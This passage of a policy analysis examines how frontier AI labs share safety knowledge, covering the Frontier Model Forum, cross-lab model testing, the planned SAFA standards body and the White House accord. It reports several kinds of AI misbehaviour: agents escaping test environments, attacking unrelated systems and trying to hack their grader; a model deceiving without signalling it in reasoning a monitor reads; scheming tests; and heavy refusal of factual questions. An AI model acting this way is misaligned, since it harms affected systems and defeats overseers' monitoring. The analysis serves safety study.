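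This limit is probably easier to enforce for some categories than for others. Information about a jailbreak is mainly useful for stopping that jailbreak. But a company that hears about a rival's new hacking ability may respond by speeding up its own work, and no one could prove that it broke the rules. The FMF does not explain how it checks that members comply.

It does say that it has built legal and technical systems to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. A regulator may suspect rivals of colluding if they exchange confidential information. OpenAI seems fairly relaxed about this risk. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A Chinese account of the same news, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施*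 (2026), adds that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust exemption, and that its head of global policy compared the work to cooperation on aviation safety. This is only the company's opinion. A regulator would probably be less concerned by a warning about hackers than by an agreement to delay a product.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that member companies will share less if telling the group about a problem could oblige them to tell a regulator too. American nuclear operators had a similar reason to keep problems from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the Three Mile Island accident. The Forum's answer is mandatory reporting for serious incidents and voluntary sharing for near misses and other early signs of trouble.

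### What members shared in the first year

Before the agreement, the FMF had tried out the idea with work from two members. It arranged briefings for researchers at the other companies on several jailbreaks Anthropic had found and on OpenAI's reports about malicious users. Since both companies published this material anyway, the other members gained at most the briefings and perhaps some extra time to respond.

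The exchange later became more substantial. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the group's February 2026 progress report, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The FMF also used the shared information to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might write. It plans to distribute some tools that are too sensitive to publish, and these would be club goods.

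In May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and said that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It gave no figures, so outsiders don't know how many warnings each company sent and received, or how quickly it acted on them. The Forum depends on its members' support, so it has a reason to describe their cooperation favourably.

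The most useful missing figure is the share of warnings that were new to the companies receiving them. The FMF could ask members to mark each warning as new or already known. If the best-informed member already knew 45 of the 50 warnings it received while another member knew only five, that would be strong evidence of nested knowledge. The FMF could publish these totals without revealing any vulnerability.

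The agreement was still running after more than a year, which suggests that members find it worthwhile. But belonging to the group also makes a company look responsible, and a company gives up little by sharing a few jailbreaks. SEMATECH's members kept paying for their consortium after the government stopped, which is stronger evidence that they valued it.

The FMF also does less than INPO. It passes on warnings but describes no reviews of whether members act on them, so a company could ignore a warning. None of the three categories deals mainly with a lab's own accidents, such as a model leaving its test environment, although some accidents might count as vulnerabilities or as evidence of a dangerous ability. If accident records are as scattered as they seem, the agreement may leave out some of the lessons that leading labs most need from others.

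### Why leaders gain from warnings about attacks

Each company sees only the attacks on its own systems, so even the best-informed lab can learn from the Frontier Model Forum about attacks it hasn't seen.

Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak that works on all six members' models and tries it on one company at a time, in random order. If the companies don't share information, each learns about the jailbreak only when it is attacked. If the first target immediately warns the others, each company has a five-in-six chance (83%) of hearing about the jailbreak before it is attacked, regardless of how much it knows about safety.

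Attackers may prefer the strongest model. If the leader is twice as likely as any other member to be the first target, its chance of a warning falls to 71%, while each of the others has an 86% chance. The leader still gains a lot, though less than the rest. It sends every warning and receives none only if attackers always start with it. If they instead practise on companies with weaker safeguards, the leader gains the most.

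The example exaggerates the benefit in some ways. Many jailbreaks work on only one company's models, and a company may need weeks to confirm an attack and find a defence. Still, a company gives away little by sharing such warnings.

### Sharing evidence of distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, records the answers, and trains a cheaper model to give similar ones. Many developers distill their own models, but frontier labs forbid competitors from distilling the labs' models.

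Citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the FMF to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. They were mainly concerned about Chinese competitors.

Pooling helps because a copier can spread its prompts across several companies. Suppose each company investigates any group of linked accounts that sends more than a million prompts a month. A copier that sends 800,000 prompts to each of the three companies would stay below every company's threshold. If the companies compared payment details or network addresses, they could discover that the same customer was sending 2.4 million in total.

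There is a reasonable safety argument for stopping this copying. A copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and if its developer releases the weights, nobody can recall it. Copying also helps trailing labs catch up, which can make a race more dangerous in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

But the labs would have a strong commercial reason to stop distillation even if it were safe, because a cheap imitation takes customers from the original. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that critics consider distillation a standard part of AI development. They also find it awkward for Anthropic to complain about copying after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The second criticism is about hypocrisy and doesn't affect whether distillation is dangerous.

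The exchange probably serves both safety and commercial purposes, and its details would show which matters more. A safety programme would concentrate on prompts about topics such as hacking and biology, and would warn every developer whose model someone might copy for its dangerous abilities. A commercial programme would give equal priority to the mass copying of ordinary programming answers. The companies have not disclosed which prompts they look for.

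Leaders may gain more than anyone from this exchange, because the strongest models are the most worth copying. A benefit like this, separate from any lessons learned, could bring a leader into a pool. But it is a poor basis for a pool that includes laggards, because the leaders may suspect some of them of copying.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those for its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some model safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

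OpenAI's main results were:

| Test | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping a secret | Hide a password in the model's instructions, then try to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Ask 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Admitting ignorance | Ask factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements |
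| Scheming | Run 13 scenarios that tempt a model to cheat or lie, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning did worse |

The tests gave Anthropic specific problems to investigate. Its models were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased in the past tense, such as questions about how people used to do something harmful, while o3 resisted these better. OpenAI also noticed that o3 usually stated in its written reasoning when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it went on to deceive. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would therefore have been less likely to detect deception by Opus 4.

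In the other direction, Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including requests for instructions on making drugs. OpenAI said these findings broadly matched its existing priorities, so by its own account it learned few surprising things about its weaknesses. It did find value in Anthropic's more unusual tests, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. (Companies also have some reason to say they were already working on a problem that a competitor has found.)

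OpenAI also learned about its own tests. On the jailbreak test, the Claude models seemed to do slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read the answers and concluded that most of the difference came from mistakes by the grading software. For example, Opus 4 responded to a prompt about how a landlord could covertly keep out families and disabled people with advice on choosing tenants legally, and the software marked this as a failure because it wasn't a blunt refusal. The software made such mistakes less often with OpenAI's own models, so the weakness would have been harder to find by testing only those.

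In another test, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving them the answer, then tried to talk it into giving the answer anyway. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or pity, such as a request on behalf of a blind student, but was more easily fooled by a claim that the rules had changed. The pattern was reversed for o3. Because the models had different weaknesses, each company might have had something to teach the other, assuming it understood why its own model did well.

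The two companies' models shared some weaknesses. A calm message from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching fooled six of the seven model versions tested. OpenAI had developed most of the scheming scenarios to trip up its own smaller reasoning models, yet the two companies' models schemed at nearly the same rate overall. This supports the idea that a lab can learn from another lab's failures, because a scenario that exposes a weakness in one company's model may well expose one in another's.

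OpenAI cautioned against comparing the companies too precisely. It knew its own models better, and human testers had written some of the prompts to defeat those models. The scenarios were also deliberately extreme, so the results don't show how often the models misbehave in normal use.

### What the labs could learn without an exchange

OpenAI ran all its tests of Claude through Anthropic's public interface. It could have obtained many of the results without Anthropic's cooperation, but not those that depended on relaxed safeguards. A year later, Anthropic (2026) ran its own simulations on models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI to look for harmful behaviour by AI agents. A lab gains from cooperating only what it can't learn from such tests.

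The 2025 exercise also put little at risk, because the models were already on sale and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Even so, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests because of a dispute over its terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

Cooperation would be much more valuable for unreleased models. A rival's testers might find a danger before it reached the public, and would bring methods the developer's own staff had not thought of. Leakage would also do the developer much more harm, since the testers would see what the next model could do months early.

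### The agreement that failed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that they were drawing up contracts when they abandoned the plan for unknown reasons. They don't seem to have tested each other's models since.

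Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests three obstacles. Testers would learn where a rival's model breaks. They could use its outputs for distillation. If a lab released a model after a rival warned it of a danger, the warning would be evidence against the lab in court. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar scheme, said the liability would be "enormous". Ehsan has no direct evidence that any of these obstacles ended the talks.

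The liability argument is more complicated than it sounds, because a warning can also save a lab money. Suppose a model has a flaw with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and that a court would triple what the lab has to pay if it had ignored a warning. Its expected liability is $10 million without a warning. If it gets a warning and can fix the flaw for $5 million, it is $5 million better off. But suppose the only fix is a delay that costs $100 million. The lab would rather release the model anyway, and its expected liability rises to $30 million, so the warning has made it $20 million worse off. (The numbers are illustrative.)

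Liability therefore gives a lab the most reason to avoid the tests the public most needs, which are those that may find serious problems that are expensive to fix. Ehsan argues that requiring every lab to accept outside tests would help, because no company could then avoid a damaging record by staying out. He also warns that letting two dominant companies certify each other could make it harder for new competitors to enter the market and do little to improve safety.

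FMF members accept some of the same legal risk when they receive warnings about jailbreaks, so liability doesn't rule out all sharing. But a general warning about an attack contains less information about a particular product than a rival's full test report does. Labs may be willing to exchange warnings long before they are willing to exchange full test reports.

### Research that labs do together

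Researchers from competing labs also write papers together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, has seven authors. Four work at Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, and the other three work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

They study reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding the results they want. This can also encourage unwanted traits. For example, if flattering answers earn higher rewards, the model will flatter people more. They introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that developers can treat the cause of a bad trait and not just its symptoms. They tested the framework on several training set-ups.

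In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs published another joint paper, on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. According to OpenAI's summary, the paper concludes that this monitoring is an effective but fragile way to detect possible scheming.

Joint research, like SEMATECH's equipment tests, can benefit leading labs even if they already know the same things. It also needn't reveal much, because a researcher can contribute mathematical skill or results from a small experiment without telling the others how their employer trains its best model.

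One author per lab is a small commitment, however, and Apollo's authors say the wider research agenda is theirs and not necessarily shared by the other authors or institutions. The paper is also a public good, so it gives laggards no reason to join a club, and a leader could have waited for others to write it. A lab that takes part mainly gains some influence over which questions the researchers study and a better understanding of the answers.

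### Whether only near equals gain

The cross-tests are good evidence that even a leading lab has something to learn from other developers. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's safety index for 2026, and a year earlier each had found weaknesses in the other's models. The only two contributions that the FMF has publicly credited to particular companies also came from these two labs, so each could learn from what the other supplied.

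There is less evidence against the weaker claim that leaders gain least. Meta scored half as high as Anthropic in the index and is entitled to the same warnings through the FMF. Meta may well have learned more from them than Anthropic did, but nobody outside the group can tell without figures on what each member already knew.

The cross-tests and the distillation exchange involved only the top two or three companies, and both lab employees on the December paper came from the top two. The FMF has a broader membership that includes Meta and Amazon. Amazon's best open-weight model was about six months behind the leading proprietary model in Raschka's comparison, so companies can exchange warnings without being equally advanced. But all six members are well-funded American companies, and none of the exchanges includes xAI, Mistral or a Chinese developer.

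The developers left out of these exchanges may still have something to offer, because they see attacks of their own. The leaders chose their partners, and they may have excluded other developers because they distrusted them, feared legal trouble or saw them as copiers.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) may soon provide a better test. In February 2026, it said it intended to try sharing information with companies outside the group, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It has not named the companies. If current members learn something new from the newcomers' warnings about as often as they do from one another's, leaders can gain from developers well outside their own circle. If they already know nearly everything the newcomers share, the benefits may be limited to companies closer to their level.

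## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). If these leading labs have little to learn from other developers, they must either expect to learn from each other or have a reason other than learning.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

The plan grew out of an essay by the head of Google DeepMind. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokers. The industry pays for it, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI version would work roughly like this:

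1. The body picks a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that meets it counts as "frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open.
2. The developer gives the body access to the model up to 30 days before release. This is voluntary at first.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. It updates its tests often and eventually writes its own secret ones, so that developers can't tune their models to them.
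4. Once the process has proved reliable, frontier models have to pass it before they can enter the US market.

Most of the money would come from industry, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the other leaders' plans, which were similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power to block a release. OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred a US-led international forum, like the one for nuclear energy. Altman still praised Hassabis's proposal, and one of Anthropic's founders called it excellent.

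Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that Bloomberg reported within three days that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which the Treasury secretary had helped develop.

The federal plan then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the order, according to 李's Chinese account of the same events, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House reportedly told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before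 the government did any more.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on AI companies to coordinate. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan, who said the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

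Apart from OpenAI's confirmation, nearly everything about SAFA comes from unnamed people:

| Feature | Status |
| --- | --- |
| The three companies are working on a standards body | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Reported aim |
| Support for outside testing before release | Reported plan |
| Rules for reporting safety and security incidents | Reported plan |
| Qualifications for independent auditors | Reported plan |
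| Specific practices to replace the labs' earlier voluntary promises | Reported plan |
| SAFA running its own tests | Reportedly under discussion |
| Membership and penalties | Apparently undecided |

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, about becoming chief executive of SAFA. As of early December, they do not appear to have launched the body or named anyone to run it.

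Hassabis originally proposed a federal body, which could eventually have kept an unsafe model off the American market. SAFA is private, so it can only expel or embarrass a member unless its members sign contracts that let it do more.

The standards body would also pool few lessons. Its tests, auditors and common way to report incidents would be shared inputs, like those SEMATECH provided. Members could learn from the incident reports, but only if the reports go to other labs, and it is unclear who would receive them.

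### Assurance about what rivals are doing

A lab that delays a release for safety testing loses ground to any rival that doesn't. In the earlier example, a lab earns an extra $3 billion from being 90 days ahead, so delaying by 30 days on its own would cost it about $1 billion. If its rivals all delayed by 30 days too, it would keep its lead and lose much less. This benefit comes from the rivals' delays rather than from any safety lesson, so it doesn't depend on how much the lab already knows.

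*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for this kind of coordination. It argues that labs should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and that coordination would let them do so without giving up their commercial advantage. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had reported that AI's leading figures were coming to think a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

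Whether assurance would be enough depends on what a lab could gain by cheating. Suppose two labs are deciding whether to slow down for a year. The table shows what one of them would gain, in billions of dollars, compared with what it would get if both raced. The numbers are illustrative and include the value of avoiding accidents.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab slows down | 3 | −5 |
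| Lab races | 2 | 0 |

Here the lab wants to slow down if its rival does. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability p, it expects 3p − 5(1 − p) from slowing down and 2p from racing, so it should slow down only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. An inspector's report might make it that confident even if a press release from the rival doesn't.

If the lab could instead gain $4 billion a year by racing against a slow rival, it would do better by racing, whatever the rival did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and knowing that the rival will slow down isn't enough to make the lab do the same. Its choice then depends on how quickly the rival would find out and start racing again. A lab caught after three months would gain $4 billion × 0.25 = $1 billion over the year, less than the $3 billion it would have made by keeping its word. It would make more by cheating only if the rival took more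 than nine months to catch it.

For this reason, Amodei's first step, which is to put outside evaluators inside each lab, is probably more important to a slowdown than tests before release. A lab that raced in secret could train a much stronger model for months before a release test revealed it. Amodei wants the evaluators to have the same sort of access as employees and to look at how the lab trains its models as well as at the finished products. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, badges and company laptops.

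Mutual assurance is partly a club good. Members can make their promises to slow down conditional on other members doing the same, and evaluators can keep their detailed findings within the group. But everyone benefits if slower development prevents accidents, and developers outside the group also get a chance to catch up. By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best proprietary one in early December. If the leading labs delayed by 30 days three times and the open-weight model's developer never did, the gap would shrink to three days.

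There is good evidence that people at the labs want this assurance. More than 1,200 employees asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they included Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared standards.

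The companies' actions are weaker evidence than their statements. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI has promised to do the same, but letting in an evaluator is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, doubts that companies with so much money at stake will restrain themselves if they aren't sure their competitors will too. That doubt is also a good argument for a standards body that could give them more assurance about their competitors.

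*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes another way for safety practices to spread, which doesn't require a club. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his strategy, which would work best for practices that researchers like and that don't cost much. A competitor probably wouldn't delay a valuable product to win over a few recruits.

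The same essay outlines a possible law limiting how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei therefore seems to doubt that the labs can sufficiently assure one another through a private body.

### Credibility, influence and legal cover

A leading lab might also join SAFA to win public trust. SAFA could deny outsiders a certificate, but they would still benefit if people came to trust AI companies in general. Hassabis expects the status of "frontier lab" to carry prestige, but under his proposal a company would earn it by building a sufficiently capable model, regardless of how careful the company is. A certificate for passing SAFA's audits would be worth more to a safe lab.

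The companies care about public trust. Even Zuckerberg, who had opposed the federal plan, spoke at the White House about the need to build confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But a body the companies run themselves may not be able to provide that trust. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and Stan notes that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

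Much may depend on whom SAFA appoints. 李 reports that the people discussed as scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the federal centre that tests AI models. Some of those discussed had reportedly not been approached. Barnes and Christiano are both respected experts, but Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so other labs might question his independence. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the idea, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worries by setting up new organisations.

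Influence over the rules is easier to keep from outsiders, since a company without a seat has no vote. SAFA would decide which benchmarks make a model subject to evaluation and who qualifies to audit it. A lab that is good at preventing misuse by hackers but bad at detecting deception would benefit from standards that focus on hacking. The founders' choices could also outlast SAFA, because a government that has told companies to reach a consensus first may well start with the standards they agreed on.

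All three chief executives published detailed regulatory proposals within five weeks of each other, so they evidently want a say in regulation. OpenAI also supports standards work outside the planned body. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes its support for Appia, an effort to turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can use. Appia intends to make its specifications open, which shows that companies can influence a standard and still let everyone use it.

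The labs may also want protection from competition law, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products could look like a cartel. Lawmakers could exempt any company that cooperates in a certain way, including companies outside the standards body, or exempt only the members of an approved body.

The evidence on this motive is mixed. Amodei says that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, but Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. In July, Senators Banks and Schiff introduced a bill that would give labs a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Labs already share such information through the Frontier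 Model Forum, and the exemption would probably not cover an agreement to slow down.

SAFA's private status makes this problem worse, because its members could not point to a federal agency that supervises what they do together, as FINRA's member firms can.

Finally, the leaders may hope that a private body will spare them stricter regulation.

### Shared fate and the incidents of 2026

Nuclear utilities and chemical companies joined their industries' programmes partly because other firms' accidents hurt them. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments, which gave a chance to see whether AI companies are also hurt by each other's accidents.

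In the more serious incident, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. Amodei says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

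Amodei also argues that every frontier company should act as though the incident had happened to it, and acknowledges that Anthropic had similar but less severe incidents. BP's rivals did the opposite when they told Congress in 2010 that they would have drilled the well differently. Amodei may have refused to blame OpenAI because he believed the whole industry would suffer. But blaming a competitor would have been risky anyway, because Anthropic had its own incidents to explain.

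CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

These inquiries are weaker evidence of shared fate than they seem, because each company had let its own agents escape. Two drivers who both get speeding tickets don't share a fate. A better test is whether a company suffered because of somebody else's incident. There are a few signs of this:

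- The Federal Trade Commission said that people at other AI companies had received demands for testimony too, according to Axios.
- Washington restricted or delayed access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over the summer because of fears about hacking, and then did the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The first case may have made the second more likely, though GPT-5.6 might have worried officials without it.
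- Google helped to plan SAFA although it was not one of the two companies under investigation. It had proposed the idea earlier, however, so the inquiries can't have been its original reason.

Other evidence suggests the damage to rivals was small. Karpf observed in mid-September that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters, was preparing to go public, and was beating OpenAI in the market. OpenAI, by contrast, said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. So the company with the worst incident may have lost more than its main rival, as one would expect if each firm bears most of the damage from its own accidents.

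Barnett and King measured how chemical accidents affected other chemical firms, but nobody has yet done the same for AI incidents and other developers. Their method needs share prices, so it would not have worked for OpenAI or Anthropic while both were private, but a researcher could try it on Google's parent company and Meta. Even then, minor incidents might be a poor guide to the effects of a disaster, as they were for chemical firms before Bhopal.

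A disaster might hurt the leading labs less than expected if governments responded by stopping every lab at once. Frontier labs would lose revenue, as oil companies did during the drilling ban, but they would keep their positions relative to one another. The worst outcome for a leader is a rule that restricts it but not its competitors.

### Whether the danger comes from laggards

Strong operators in the nuclear industry worried about weak ones, but the AI agents that escaped belonged to the two companies with the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. These companies also have some of the most capable models, and a weaker model might not have been able to break into another company's systems. The escapes therefore don't mean that the two companies are less careful than other developers.

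For now, each leading lab probably has more to fear from the other leaders than from developers who know less about safety. A body with only three members can deal with much of this danger without teaching anyone the basics. Each lab also needs to know whether its rivals are applying what they know, which may explain why the labs are more interested in inspecting one another than in pooling lessons.

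This reason for a small club won't last long if other developers catch up. Suppose only the three founders have models that could cause a serious accident, and each is equally likely to cause one. SAFA then covers all the risk each founder faces from other firms. If five more developers reach the same level a few months later and stay outside, SAFA covers only two of the seven other firms, or 29% of the risk. If the newcomers are also less careful, it covers even less.

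### Developers outside the first round

SAFA would probably not evaluate Meta's models or those of many open-weight developers in its first round. 李 attributes this to the vague definition of a frontier model, and says the standards could apply to these companies later if their models reached the threshold.

A capability threshold is a reasonable explanation, since both groups were behind the three founders. But there may be other reasons. Three companies can reach an agreement more easily than ten, especially if one of the others is run by a public opponent of the federal plan. Hassabis also wants labs to work with the standards body on critical flaws found after release, but developers of open-weight models can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

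Being left out spares these developers the cost of the first evaluations, but it may also leave them with no say in the standards they later have to meet, which is critics' main objection. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said that everyone agreed on the need for guardrails, and that the dispute was about who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

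The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing. If testing a model cost $10 million, for example, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the test, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya went further, saying that Amodei was making the case for ending open source and concentrating power in Anthropic.

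The labs have two main replies. Hassabis's proposal exempts any model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and gives open-source developers representation on the board. Amodei has said that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow down frontier companies rather than smaller ones, Fortune (2026) reported in August.

The exemption answers the objection about most start-ups, because they would pay nothing. It helps a small company less if it is about to catch up, because it would have to start paying just as it became a serious competitor. A fee based on revenue would solve this. At a rate of 0.02%, the start-up would pay $10,000. The exemption also doesn't address Gomez's complaint, since SAFA would set the threshold and its founders would run SAFA. Giving some of the seats to smaller developers, as Hassabis suggested for his version, would address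 that complaint better, but it is unclear whether SAFA will do so.

Zuckerberg objected to government involvement as well as to the three labs' plans for it. He had questioned the need for new AI regulation but did not oppose audits. His position makes sense if he sees a common body as the problem, because such a body could give Meta's competitors influence over when Meta releases a model and what it has to prove first. If each company arranges its own checks, no rival gets that influence, and a mistake in one company's standards doesn't spread to the others.

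However, separate checks give rivals much less assurance. A company that chooses its own auditor and standard can pass without showing rivals how it compares with them. In the earlier table, a lab needed to be 83% sure that its rival would slow down, and it could hardly get that confidence from an audit whose terms the rival had set.

### The White House accord

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September, five days after the report about SAFA. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories also promised to share best practices. Open Magazine names Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as participants in the White House meeting.

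| | SAFA | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Those three plus others, including Meta and xAI |
| Status | Reported plan | Signed |
| Who sets the standard | A common body | Mainly each company |
| Who checks | Auditors that meet SAFA's requirements, and possibly SAFA | The company's own staff, outside auditors and the board |
| Legal force | None | None so far |

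The accord attracted more companies, probably because it required less of them. Zuckerberg, for example, could sign it without letting a rival judge Meta's models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord created no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

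Leading labs can easily keep a promise to share best practices, because they have often already published the practices they are happy to describe. Sharing these practices would help the weaker signatories most, if they don't already know them. A leading lab could learn from other companies' records of failures, but those are much more sensitive, and a company can share its best practices without mentioning its failures.

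The accord also gives companies with poor records as much credit for signing as those with good ones, a weakness it shares with Responsible Care in its early years. xAI scored far below Anthropic in the safety index, yet both can now say they have signed up to audits and board oversight. A leading lab that wants credit for being careful would need a stricter body, and SAFA will be one only if it publishes which members fail its audits.

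## AI developers behind the frontier

Developers that trail the frontier labs could pool safety knowledge among themselves. In the example with 100 lessons, a club without the leader still worked when the firms' knowledge was scattered but failed when it was nested, so the members would have to know different things. They would also need benefits that outsiders can't get, since otherwise a firm could stay out and save the fees. The entry rules would have to keep out firms that only want to look safe.

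Three existing groups give some idea of whether this could work. China's AI Industry Alliance organises safety commitments, IBM and Meta founded an association for open AI development called the AI Alliance, and a non-profit called ROOST gives away safety tools.

| | Chinese safety commitments | AI Alliance | ROOST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | December 2024 | December 2023 | February 2025 |
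| Participants | 22 companies (January 2026) | More than 50 organisations (at launch) | Several corporate backers; anyone can use the tools |
| What they share | Short descriptions of their practices, and a set of safety tests | Open research and software | Free software and safety models |
| Checks on participants | Outside verification proposed | Undecided at launch | No safety label to protect |
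| Google, OpenAI or Anthropic | None | None at launch | Google and OpenAI |

### China's safety commitments

The first 17 companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, secure their data and infrastructure, tell the public about risks and do safety research. They also promised "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" but did not define them. Five more companies, including the phone makers Honor and Vivo, had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025).

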